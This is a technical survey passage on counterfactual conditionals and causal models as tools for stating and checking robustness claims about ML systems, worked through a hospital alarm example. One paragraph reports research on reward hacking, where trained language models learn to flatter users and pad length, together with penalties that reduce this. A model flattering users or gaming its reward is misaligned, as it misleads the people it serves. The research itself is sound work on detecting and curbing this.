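On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, the chain becomes valid if its first step also works in reverse. If a dim room would have meant dark photographs and dark photographs would have meant a dim room, then whatever would have been true in a dim room would also have been true with dark photographs. This rule is called *reciprocity*. But ordinary speakers don't always accept it. In *New Experimental Evidence against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, McHugh and Klochowicz (2024) gave 80 native English speakers three scenarios that tested the rule. Half of the participants rejected it in at least one scenario, and on average, people who accepted the premises rejected the conclusion in 28% of cases. Engineers can still define "would" as Lewis does, but they can't assume that their readers will draw the same conclusions from it.

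The closest-alternative interpretation fits better when only small departures are in question. If an investigator knows that the offset drifts by a few hundredths, only the readings near 2 matter, so the investigator can ignore what happens at 3.

### Changing which alternatives count

One reply is that people who talk about readings above 2 never meant to ignore 3. On a *strict conditional* analysis, "if A, then C" is true when C holds at every accessible world where A holds, so antecedent strengthening is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of this analysis attribute the apparent counterexamples to context. While everyone is thinking about small drifts, only readings near 2 are accessible, and the claim that the alarm would have been right above 2 is true. When someone asks about 3, that reading becomes accessible and the same claim becomes false. The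 inference looked invalid only because the set of accessible alternatives changed between sentences.

This amounts to the region reading, with the region depending on the conversation. A supporter of Lewis can reach the same verdict by reordering the worlds. If the context makes every reading above 2 and up to 4 equally close, then 2.1 is no closer than 3, and the claim about readings above 2 is false because the system fails at some of them. The two sides disagree about how conversation works, but on either account someone has to decide whether 3 counts, because the "above 2" wording doesn't settle it.

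A written safety claim needs to include that decision, because someone who reads it years later can't ask what the speakers had in mind. "At every reading above 2 and up to 3, with the severity still at 1" is clumsy, but a claim with that wording is false of this alarm on either account.

### Inputs as worlds

The alarm example treated readings as worlds, and *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) treats each possible input to a classifier as a world. A *norm*, a mathematical measure of the size of a difference, determines how close two inputs are. A statement that the classifier makes a given prediction is true at a world if the classifier makes that prediction for that input.

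Asher and colleagues want to explain decisions such as a bank's refusal of a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 a year. The bank might tell her that she would have got the loan if her income had been €100,000. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a counterfactual of this kind is true exactly when there is a matching minimal change to the input that produces the new prediction. They also point out that an *adversarial perturbation*, the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's answer, is essentially a counterfactual "by a different name".

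The size of that change is useful for robustness because it supplies what the claim about readings above 2 left out. The smallest change that sets off the alarm is 0.5, which is also the radius at which the region claim becomes false. We therefore learn more from searching for the closest failure than from a statement that the closest alternatives are fine.

Asher and colleagues restrict each feature to finitely many values, which guarantees that there is a closest alternative. Their simplest norm also assumes that the features are independent and include everything causally relevant, and they acknowledge that both assumptions are false for typical learning systems. Stating one true counterfactual can also conceal another. The woman might have got the loan with a higher income, but she might also have got it with her actual income if she had been a man. Their statements describe what the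 classifier predicts, so a robustness claim would also need a rule for what the classifier *should* have predicted.

### Whole runs of a system

A bedside alarm runs for days at a time, so a claim about it may concern a long sequence of readings. Computer scientists describe such sequences with *temporal logic*, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". Finkbeiner and Siber combine temporal logic with Lewis's counterfactuals. Their possible worlds are *traces*, infinite sequences that record what a system does at each step.

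Their example is an elevator that serves a bottom, a middle and a top floor. In the actual trace, it starts at the bottom and alternates between the bottom and middle floors forever. They count one alternative trace as at least as close to the actual trace as another if the second changes every move that the first changes. "If the elevator had eventually moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor" is true, since two moves up in a row always take it there.

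The limit assumption fails in this setting even though the elevator has only three floors and two kinds of move. The antecedent "if the elevator had eventually moved only downwards" is true if the elevator moves only down from the start. A closer trace keeps the first trip up and back and has only downward moves after that. Keeping two trips is closer still, and so on. Every extra trip restores one more of the original moves, so no trace is the closest. The actual trace doesn't make the antecedent true, because its upward moves never stop.

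A different problem arises because some traces can't be ranked by closeness. Suppose someone claims that if the elevator had eventually moved up twice in a row, it would have been at the top floor two steps after the start. If only the second move changes from down to up, the elevator is at the top after two steps. If only the fourth move changes, it first reaches the top after four. Neither trace is closer than the other, because they change different moves, and no trace with fewer changes has two upward moves in a row. The claim should therefore be false. But Finkbeiner and Siber's version of Lewis's condition requires only that the consequent hold at *some* trace satisfying the antecedent and at every closer trace that also satisfies it. The trace with the changed second move meets this condition, so the claim counts as true.

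Lewis's 1973 wording is equivalent to that version when all worlds can be ranked, but when they can't, it can make the opposite error and count a claim as false when it should be true. For example, it should be true that if the elevator had eventually moved up twice in a row, its first move would still have been up, because the smallest changes that produce two upward moves in a row leave the first move alone. Lewis's wording requires a single trace that is closer than every trace where the antecedent is true and the first move is down. No trace is closer than all of these, because they don't all change the same later moves, so the claim comes out false. Lewis recognised this problem in 1981.

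Finkbeiner and Siber's solution is an operator they call "universal would". Leaving aside the vacuous case, A universal-would C is true when, for every world h where A holds,

there is a world j, at least as close as h, where A holds, such that C holds at every world at least as close as j where A holds.

Whichever direction we approach the actual world from, C has to hold once we are close enough. This condition gives the right answer for both elevator claims, and the operator matches Lewis's "would" whenever all worlds can be ranked. Lewis proposed a condition of the same form in 1981.

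Inputs to machine learning systems are often hard to rank too. It isn't obvious whether a slightly darker photograph is closer to the original than a slightly blurred one. If we leave the two unranked, the weaker "would" can make it true that a model would still have worked on a "darker or more blurred" photograph even if it works under only one of these changes. Universal "would" requires the model to work under small changes of both kinds.

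Finkbeiner and Siber also prove that a computer can settle such claims. Their logic uses an extension of ordinary temporal logic that can express, for example, that something eventually happens at an odd-numbered step. Provided that the same language can describe the possible traces and the similarity relation, two problems are *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm always gives the correct answer:

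- whether any trace satisfies a given formula
- whether a particular trace satisfies it, if that trace eventually repeats a loop

The guarantee does not cover speed. No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the worst-case time for checking formulas even in the underlying temporal logic, and each counterfactual adds to their procedure's running time. They suggest that simpler fragments may be more practical.

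The 2023 logic doesn't allow counterfactuals inside other temporal operators, so it can't express "at every moment, if the alarm is right, it would also have been right with a slightly higher reading". *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) removes this restriction and adds an operator for what an agent knows. The paper applies the new logic to systems with several agents. In one example, a recruiter chooses a preferred job type and gender, an applicant chooses a job type and gender to apply with, and the applicant gets an offer if the choices match. One requirement is that whenever applicants don't get an offer, they know of some attributes with which they might have got one. The system meets this requirement if applicants later see the recruiter's preferences, but not if the preferences stay hidden, even though the applicants' chances are the same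 in both cases. Checking such requirements is still decidable for systems with finitely many states.

### Antecedents that list several shifts

Safety claims often list several changes, and the closest-alternative account can count such a claim as true even when the system would fail under one of them. Consider "had the reading been 2.2 or 3, the system would have met its specification". The closer of the two readings is 2.2, where the alarm is rightly silent, so the claim is true on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts. Most people would take it to mean that the system would have met its specification at both readings, but it fails at 3.

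Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested how people understand a related pair of sentences. In their crowdsourced experiment, participants judged sentences about a light controlled by two switches. The light is on when the switches are in the same position and off when they are in different positions. At the moment both switches are up, so the light is on. Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang (2016), in *Breaking de Morgan's law in counterfactual antecedents*, give the two crucial sentences. Both say that the light would be off, but they have different antecedents:

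- "If switch A was down or switch B was down"
- "If switch A and switch B were not both up"

The two antecedents are equivalent in classical logic, by De Morgan's law. Each is true exactly when A alone is down, B alone is down, or both are down. Moving one switch is a smaller change than moving two, so in the closest alternatives only one switch is down and the light is off. Both sentences are therefore true on the closest-alternative reading.

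The responses indicated that the first sentence can be true when the second is false. Champollion and colleagues found that only the "not both up" sentence was sensitive to what would happen with both switches down, in which case the light would be on. This counts against the idea that people consider only minimal changes, since moving both switches is not minimal. It also suggests that two antecedents can be true in the same situations and still contribute differently to a counterfactual.

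Ciardelli and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that an antecedent with "or" raises each option as a separate assumption. They also replace minimal change with a division between a *background*, which stays fixed, and a *foreground*, which can vary freely. In "if switch A was down", the position of switch B belongs to the background. In "not both up", both positions belong to the foreground, so we must also consider the case where both switches are down. In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter accepts that the experiment is a problem for theories of minimal change but argues that their replacement also makes several wrong predictions.

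The experiment concerned switches, but the same difference could affect a claim about a clinic. "Had the photographs been darker or blurred, the model would still have graded them correctly" is naturally understood to cover photographs that are darker but equally sharp, and photographs that are blurred but equally bright. If the claim instead began "Had the photographs not been both as bright and as sharp as they were", it would also cover photographs that are both darker and blurred. A model that grades correctly when either problem occurs alone, but fails when they occur together, would satisfy the first claim but not the second.

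## Interventions on a causal model

So far in the alarm example, we have only assumed that the patient's severity stays at 1. A causal model gives a reason to hold it there, which neither the region reading nor the closest-alternative reading does. The model records which quantities affect which others, and here severity affects the alarm's reading but isn't affected by it.

### The alarm as a set of equations

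A *structural causal model* has two kinds of variables. Background variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable gets its value from an equation. In the notation of *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), the equation for a variable V_j is

V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j),

where PA_j stands for the variable's direct causes, or *parents*, and U_j for its own background variable. A probability distribution over the background variables completes the model. Each equation is a *mechanism*, and the alarm has four:

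- Severity: T = U_T
- Offset: offset = U_O
- Reading: R = T + offset
- Alarm: sounds if R ≥ 2.5 and otherwise stays silent

These equations run from cause to effect. We can rearrange the third one algebraically as T = R − offset, but a high reading doesn't make anyone ill. The specification, that the alarm should sound exactly when T is at least 2, is a test we apply to the values the mechanisms produce, not a mechanism itself.

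An *intervention* replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they were. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, evaluates a counterfactual in three steps. For the claim "had the reading been 3, the system would still have met its specification", they are:

1. *Abduction*: Work out the background variables from what actually happened. The severity and the offset were both 1, so U_T = 1 and U_O = 1.
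2. *Action*: Replace the equation for the reading with R = 3. Pearl writes this as do(R = 3).
3. *Prediction*: Solve the new equations using the background values from the first step. The severity is still 1, the reading is 3, and the alarm sounds.

The claim is false because the specification requires silence for a patient with severity 1. But someone who kept every equation and inferred from the higher reading that the patient was sicker would call it true.

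In this case the facts fix every background value, but often they don't. Suppose the hospital recorded only the reading of 2, and the offset could have been 0 instead of 1, which would put the severity at 2. Abduction then gives each possibility a probability, say 90% for severity 1 and 10% for severity 2. According to *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026), a counterfactual's probability is the probability, given the evidence, that the background variables have values that make its consequent true in the modified model. With the reading set to 3, the alarm sounds either way and is right only if the severity is 2, so the probability that the system would have been right is 10%. But if the severity was 2, the system was wrong to stay silent at the actual reading of 2. Once we learn that the system met its specification at that reading, abduction rules out severity 2 and the probability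 falls to zero.

When all the background values are known, the claim is either true or false in the model, as in the definitions of *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), with no need to rank alternatives by similarity. Some minimality remains, because Pearl's modified model is, as *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) describes it, the one that enforces the intervention with the smallest changes to the equations. But the size of the change in the reading R doesn't matter, since setting R to 3 and setting it to 300 both replace one equation.

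This approach needs a more precise antecedent than Lewis's does. "Had the reading been above 2" doesn't specify what replaces the reading's equation, so the speaker has to name a value, a list of values to check, or a probability distribution. The verdict also depends on the model's accuracy. If a high reading frightened patients so much that they became more ill, the equation for severity would be wrong, and the verdict might be wrong too.

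### Observing, intervening and asking about one patient

Now consider a population in which 80% of patients have a severity of 1, 20% have a severity of 2, and the offset is always 1. The readings are therefore 2 and 3, the alarm sounds for exactly the patients who need it, and its accuracy is 100%. We can ask how well the system does at a reading of 3 in three ways, and each has a different answer:

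- *Observing*: Among patients whose reading is 3, how often is the system right? They all have a severity of 2, so it is right 100% of the time.
- *Intervening*: If someone set every patient's reading to 3, how often would the system be right? The alarm would sound for everyone, and only 20% need it.
- *Counterfactual*: Would the system have been right about this patient, whose severity was 1 and whose reading was 2, if the reading had been 3? It would not.

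We can answer only the observational question from a hospital's logs. A perfect record at readings of 3 doesn't show that the system would have been right about our patient.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) relates these questions to Pearl's steps. Observational questions don't require the action step, interventional questions don't require abduction, and counterfactual questions may require both. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, data that are enough to answer one kind of question are almost never enough to answer the next kind.

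Case-level robustness claims are counterfactual in this sense, because they start from what happened to one patient. Many population-level claims need only an intervention, despite the same "had it been" wording. To evaluate "had the clinic's photographs been darker, the model would have graded 90% of them correctly", we need to know only how often the model would be right under the changed mechanism, not which patients it would be right about. It is harder to evaluate "the model would still have been right about 90% of the patients it graded correctly", because that claim depends on both each patient's actual result and the result the same patient would have had with a darker photograph.

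*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which changing a variable alters every individual outcome but not the overall rate. Z and U are independent tosses of a fair coin, each scored 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 half the time whichever value we set Z to, but changing Z while U stays the same always changes Y. Suppose Z is whether the room is dim and Y is whether the model grades a photograph correctly. The model's accuracy is then 50% in either light, but in the other light it would have misgraded every photograph that it graded correctly.

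### Same inputs, different accuracy

Setting R to 3 is a *hard* intervention, because it replaces R's mechanism with a constant. A *soft* intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a different one that may still depend on the variable's causes or on chance. We can describe distribution shift as a change to some mechanisms while the rest stay the same. The changed model then determines the new distribution of inputs.

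Suppose someone claims that the alarm would still have been 100% accurate if half of all the readings had been 3 and the other half 2. At least three different changes could have produced those readings:

| Mechanism that changes | New mechanism | Share of patients with a reading of 3 who need the alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Half the patients have T = 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Offset | 37.5% of the patients with T = 1 have an offset of 2 | 40% | 70% |
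| Reading | The device shows 2 or 3 at random | 20% | 50% |

If more patients had been severely ill, the alarm would have sounded for every severely ill patient and nobody else. If the offset had changed, 30% of all patients would have had a severity of 1, an offset of 2 and a false alarm. The system would have been right about the other 70%, made up of the 50% with a severity of 1 and a reading of 2 and the 20% with a severity of 2. If the device had shown 2 or 3 at random, the alarm would have been right about half the patients with a severity of 1 (40% of all patients) and half of those with a severity of 2 (10% of all patients).

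The system and the distribution of its inputs are the same in every row, so the input distribution does not determine the accuracy. Even if we also know that the severities stayed the same, the accuracy could be anything from 30%, if every patient with a severity of 2 had a reading of 2, to 70%, if they all had a reading of 3.

The first row applies under the covariate-shift assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same. In the original population, every patient with a reading of 3 needed the alarm and no patient with a reading of 2 did. If that is still true when half the readings are 3, half the patients need the alarm and the accuracy is 100%. Here, the assumption therefore implies that the extra high readings came from sicker patients.

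Sometimes there is a causal reason to expect P(Y|X) to stay the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) explains that the distribution of a variable given its causes doesn't change as long as nobody intervenes on the variable itself. This supports the covariate-shift assumption when the inputs cause the label. For the alarm, the causation runs the other way, from the severity to the reading. P(Y|X) stays the same despite the change in severity only because the offset is always 1, which means each reading determines the severity exactly.

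### Changing a hospital's testing policy

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a medical example in which P(Y|X) changes. A model predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. In their simulation, half of the patients have the disease, and doctors order the test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, so a patient with a test order has a 73% chance of having the disease.

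Thams and colleagues represent a new testing policy by adding a number δ to the *log-odds* of a test, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the doctor orders one. If δ = 1 for every patient, doctors would test 88% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones. The probability that a patient with a test order has the disease would then be only 64%, although the disease is as common as before and the test works the same way.

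They then look for the shift within a size limit that most harms the model's performance. Without this limit, and if δ can differ between sick and healthy patients, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital would do. In an experiment with synthetic photographs of faces, they changed the probabilities of attributes such as baldness and lipstick, using 31 numbers to describe each shift. The worst shifts their method found within a size limit of 2 reduced a gender classifier's average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. With a limit of 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

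The same method works for changes that don't correspond to a causal mechanism, but the result may then describe a situation that could not occur. Thams and colleagues give the example of changing the probability that a test is ordered given the disease, while keeping fixed the distribution of age and test result given both the disease and the test order. This would change the patients' ages, which a new testing policy cannot do. Their approach also requires data on the variables whose mechanisms change, and it doesn't directly cover changes in how a face with given attributes appears in a photograph.

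### The intervention robustness problem

Thams and colleagues estimate the worst case from data, while Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, calculate a guaranteed limit on it, given a causal model. Their model is a *causal Bayesian network*, in which a table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. They add the system's prediction to the network as another variable, so they can calculate the probability of a failure such as a false negative.

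They allow two kinds of intervention. A *parametric* intervention changes the numbers in a variable's table, and a *structural* intervention can also change which variables are its parents. The change of offset in the table above is structural because it makes the offset depend on severity. A parametric intervention could give half of all patients an offset of 2 regardless of severity. Half the readings would again be 3, but 10% would be 4, and the accuracy would be 60%.

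For a set I of interventions and a failure e, the *intervention robustness problem* is to find

IntRob(I, e) = max over N′ in I of p_N′(e),

where N′ is a changed network and p_N′(e) is the probability of the failure in that network. "The system would have failed at most 5% of the time" is true when IntRob is at most 0.05. This is the region reading again, except that the alternatives are changed mechanisms instead of nearby inputs. If every pattern of offsets 1 and 2 is allowed, IntRob for the alarm is 80%, because in the worst case every patient with a severity of 1 has an offset of 2 and gets a false alarm.

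Wang and colleagues cannot check every intervention separately, because one of the sets they consider contains about 10³⁶ interventions, even if each new table makes one value certain. They convert the network and the system into an *arithmetic circuit*, a diagram of the additions and multiplications needed to calculate probabilities. Normally the circuit adds up the contributions from a variable's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. When the variable's mechanism can change, their algorithm takes the largest contribution instead, as if an adversary had chosen the value. For the alarm, an offset of 2 causes a failure if the severity is 1, and none of the offsets causes one if the severity is 2, so the result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

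One pass through the circuit gives an upper bound on IntRob, provided the circuit processes a variable's parents before the variable itself. A second algorithm gives a lower bound. It starts with one intervention and changes one part at a time to make the failure more likely, stopping when no single change does so.

Their main case study is a car insurer that predicts whether a customer's medical costs will be above a thousand, using the customer's age, driving history and make of car. In the original network, 7.2% of customers have high costs, and the classifier wrongly predicts low costs for 2.5% of all customers, so it already misses about a third of the expensive ones. Customers might adapt to get lower premiums:

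- If they can change their driving history, perhaps by hiding accidents, the upper bound on false negatives rises to 7.2%. The classifier always predicts low costs for one category of driving history, so it could miss every expensive customer.
- If they can change the cushioning in the car, the bound is 6.1%. The classifier doesn't receive any information about cushioning, so its predictions stay the same while more customers have serious injuries.
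- If they can change both of these and the make of car, the bound is 13.9%.

The cushioning changes the correct answer without changing the classifier's inputs, so a test that altered only those inputs would miss its effect.

The upper and lower bounds were close in tests. For the set of 10³⁶ interventions, which covered six variables in the insurance network, the highest probability of a false negative was between 32.75% and 34.33%. For several other sets, the two bounds were equal.

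All of these results assume that the unchanged tables are exactly right. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) relaxes this assumption by allowing each probability to lie anywhere in a given range. In its example, at most 10% of patients have a severe strain of a disease. A severe case tests positive half the time and has visible symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A doctor treats the patient when the test and the symptoms agree. The method guarantees that the failure, leaving a severe case untreated, happens to at most 7% of patients.

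The true worst case is lower than 7%. The circuit reaches 7% by using a symptom probability of 0.4 after a positive test and 0.8 after a negative one, but in the model, the probability of symptoms in severe cases doesn't depend on the test result. If that probability is s, the rule leaves a severe case untreated with probability 0.5(1 − s) + 0.5s, which is 0.5 for any s, so the true maximum is 5%. On 768 benchmark problems with known answers, the bound was too high by only 0.18 percentage points on average.

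The larger obstacle is finding a causal model to use. In *Bayesian Network Models of Causal Interventions in Healthcare Decision Making*, Velikzhanin, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022) searched the medical literature for networks to try the 2021 software on and found that more than 90% of the articles did not make their data or models available. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a related use of circuits, which needs a model of the robot's own task. After rejecting a robot's plan, the system calculates how likely the action would be to reach a required level of success if the robot changed the value of one part of it.

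### Counterfactual invariance

Another approach starts from something that should make no difference. If a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review, a program that judges whether the review is positive should give the same verdict. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of test into a definition. Let Z be the factor that shouldn't matter, and X(z) the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that the predictor, f, gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

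f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero. This is a case-level condition, but it concerns only whether the output would be the same. It supports a robustness claim if the predictor was right and Z doesn't affect the correct answer.

Requiring invariance can make a predictor less useful. Suppose we want an alarm that is invariant to the offset, since the offset shouldn't affect whether the alarm sounds. If the offset can be 1 or 2, a patient with severity 1 can have a reading of 2 or 3, and a patient with severity 2 can have a reading of 3 or 4. So an invariant alarm must respond in the same way to all three readings. An alarm that never sounds is correct for 80% of the original population whatever the offsets are, which beats the 70% in the table, but it misses every patient who needs help. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that if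 Z affects every input, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, only a predictor that always gives the same output is invariant to Z.

Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same case, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that they can check in ordinary data. These consequences depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

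Suppose a program predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the text of the review, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. An invariant predictor's outputs must then be independent of genre *among reviews with the same rating*. Now suppose the program predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is how positive the review is. Readers vote after reading the text, so the input causes the label. If a common cause, such as the type of product, makes positivity and votes associated, an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of positivity *across all reviews*.

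These conditions can conflict. Suppose that 60% of reviews of romances and 40% of reviews of horror films give a high rating. A perfect predictor of the ratings is invariant to genre, because changing the genre alone would not change the rating. It meets the condition for reviews with the same rating, but fails the condition for all reviews because it predicts high ratings more often for romances. Training it to meet the condition for all reviews would make it less accurate.

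Veitch and colleagues tested this by training the language model BERT on Amazon reviews, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In data where the label caused the text, they attached an artificial signal to the words "the" and "a" and then reversed it. With the correct penalty, as few as 1.4% of predicted labels changed. The lowest figure with the other penalty was 2.8%, and a penalty strong enough to improve invariance also reduced accuracy. They also swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. In one of the two datasets, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap.

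The correct penalty also helped when the association between positivity and the label changed. In one training set, positive reviews were usually unhelpful and negative ones usually helpful, so positivity and helpfulness matched in only 30% of reviews. When they matched in 80% of the test reviews, a model without a penalty did worse than chance, while models with the correct penalty did better. In another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the correct penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples but slightly reduced overall accuracy.

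Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor in the training data remains the best one after a shift of this kind. The shift must leave the causal relationships and the overall proportions of the labels unchanged. A predictor that isn't invariant may do better, even in the worst case. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. An invariant predictor has to ignore that extra detail, although it is useful in every dataset.

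*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) makes a similar point about predictors that use only features with a stable relationship to the label. In one example, the label is a fair coin toss. The first feature either matches the label exactly or differs from it with probability p, depending on a second feature whose mechanism can change. Neither feature qualifies as stable, so the stable predictor always gives a probability of one half, and its average squared error is 0.25. A predictor that uses both features has an average squared error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 if p is 0.1, however the second feature's mechanism changes.

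Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that passing the independence tests doesn't prove that a predictor is invariant. Fawkes and Evans show that the tests don't even guarantee that it is invariant in most cases. In their coin example, Y is independent of Z, yet changing Z changes Y every time. Better ways of enforcing independence, such as the method in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), don't solve this problem. The low rate of changed predictions in the Amazon experiment is stronger evidence of invariance, because the researchers created the altered reviews and ran the model on them.

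More recent work applies counterfactual invariance to *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sought scores that do not depend on irrelevant features, such as an answer's length or whether it flatters the user. They built a dataset in which the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. A penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced this share to 19.78%, while a penalty applied to all answers together reduced it to 62.64%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model, and reports that the resulting scores depend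 less on length than those of strong alternatives.

Reducing a model's dependence on an irrelevant feature did not always improve its answers. In the 2025 experiments on film reviews, the separate penalty reduced the model's reliance on words about music, acting or comedy, but its accuracy was 55% to 69%, compared with 70% to 78% for the ordinary reward model. In the flattery experiment, the user in each prompt suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true.

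## What is held fixed when the inputs change

Intervening on the alarm's reading leaves the patient's severity at 1. That rule gives a definite answer, but other rules are possible. Someone who hears "had the reading been 3" could just as well imagine a sicker patient, and then sounding the alarm would have been correct.

### Which facts survive a false antecedent

Consider a dry match that nobody struck and that did not light. If we imagine that someone had struck it, we can keep either its dryness or its failure to light, but not both, because a dry match lights when struck in ordinary air. The laws of nature allow us to keep the dryness and conclude that the match would have lit, or to keep the failure to light and conclude that it would have been wet.

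We can't hold fixed every fact that is logically compatible with the antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the room being dark and the match being unburnt are both compatible with someone striking the match, yet these facts seem to rule out a flame. Goodman's *cotenable* facts are roughly those that would still have been facts if the antecedent had been true, which threatens to make the definition circular. To find out whether the match would have lit, we first need to know whether it would still have been dry if struck. That is another counterfactual with the same antecedent, and it needs its own cotenable facts.

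The alarm example has the same structure. The severity was 1 and the offset was 1, so the reading, which is always their sum, was 2. A reading of 3 is possible if we keep either value fixed, but not both. If we keep the severity at 1, the offset must have been 2, and the alarm would have sounded for a patient who didn't need it. If we keep the offset at 1, the severity must have been 2, and the patient would have needed the alarm.

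A causal model escapes the circle by taking causal knowledge as given, while ordinary speakers rely on context. The encyclopedia borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. A speaker discussing Caesar's brutality would say the bomb, while one discussing his choice of weapons might say catapults. Similarly, a technician worried about faulty sensors and a doctor worried about deteriorating patients could disagree about the alarm without noticing that they have different situations in mind.

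### Editing, intervening and backtracking

There are three common policies for what to keep, and a system with two inputs shows how they differ. Suppose the hospital adds a second system that receives the reading R and a nurse's concern score. The score goes up with the patient's severity and with the number on the screen:

score = T + R + adjustment,

where the adjustment depends on the nurse and is −1 tonight. The score is therefore 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If the reading had been 3, the second system would have received one of the following:

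- *Editing* changes the reading and leaves every other input alone. The reading is 3 and the score is still 2.
- *Intervening* sets the reading to 3 and lets the effects follow. The severity is still 1, and the score goes up to 3.
- *Backtracking* keeps all the equations and changes earlier conditions. The score is 4 if the patient had been sicker, and 3 if the offset had been larger.

The equations and numbers, but not the hospital setting, come from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022), which also discusses the editing policy. A well-known method for explaining a model's decisions changes a few features and holds the rest at their actual values. For a loan applicant, the explanation might be that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough. But an applicant who earned more might also have saved more, and the prediction is only reliable if it takes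 the savings into account. Edited inputs can also be impossible. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) gives the example of advice to be younger and better educated.

Editing the inputs is the right policy when the "if" clause describes an edit, such as an attacker changing one field in a file. It is also the easiest test to run, since the tester needs only stored inputs and a program that alters them. For most other "if" clauses, editing tests the system on inputs it would not have received if the clause had been true.

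### How backtracking works

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the earlier conditions determine everything that happens. If one event had been different, then either a law would have failed or the earlier conditions would have been different. Lewis chose the first option, with a "small miracle" just before the antecedent. Pearl's interventions also fall under the first option, because they replace an equation. Backtracking keeps the laws and changes the earlier conditions.

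Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave what they describe as the first general account of backtracking for structural causal models. They write U for the background variables as they actually were, and U* for the same variables in the counterfactual situation. They then add a *backtracking conditional*,

P_B(U* | U),

which takes each possible set of actual values and assigns probabilities to the alternatives. Usually it gives the most weight to alternatives near the actual values. To evaluate a claim:

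1. Combine the ordinary distribution of the background variables with the backtracking conditional: P_B(U*, U) = P(U) P_B(U* | U).
2. Keep only the pairs in which U produces what actually happened and U* produces the antecedent, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is *cross-world abduction*.
3. Add up the probabilities over the actual values U, which leaves a distribution over U* alone.
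4. Put each U* through the unchanged equations, and find the total probability of those that make the consequent true.

In the alarm example, the facts fix the actual severity and offset at 1 each. The antecedent requires an alternative severity and offset that add up to 3. Infinitely many pairs do so, including these:

| What explains the reading of 3 | Severity | Offset | Would the alarm have been right? |
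|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Offset alone | 1 | 2 | No |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |

The alarm sounds in every row, so the claim is true exactly when the severity is at least 2.

To get a single answer, suppose that the backtracking conditional gives severity and offset independent normal distributions, each centred on its actual value of 1 with a variance of 1. If the severity is t, the offset is 3 − t, so the probability density of t is proportional to

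exp(−(t − 1)²/2 − (2 − t)²/2), which is proportional to exp(−(t − 1.5)²).

This is a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The probability that the severity is at least 2 is about 0.24, which is also the probability that the system would have met its specification.

The 0.24 can't be checked against patient records as a frequency could, because it depends on how close we decided the alternatives are. If we give severity a variance of 0.25, so that it is less likely to differ, the probability falls to 0.04. If we give the offset that variance instead and leave the variance of severity at 1, the probability rises to 0.33. No pair of positive variances brings it up to 0.5, because the mean severity is always below 2. But if the offset can't change at all, the probability jumps to 1, because a reading of 3 and an offset of 1 put the severity at exactly 2, on the specification's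 boundary.

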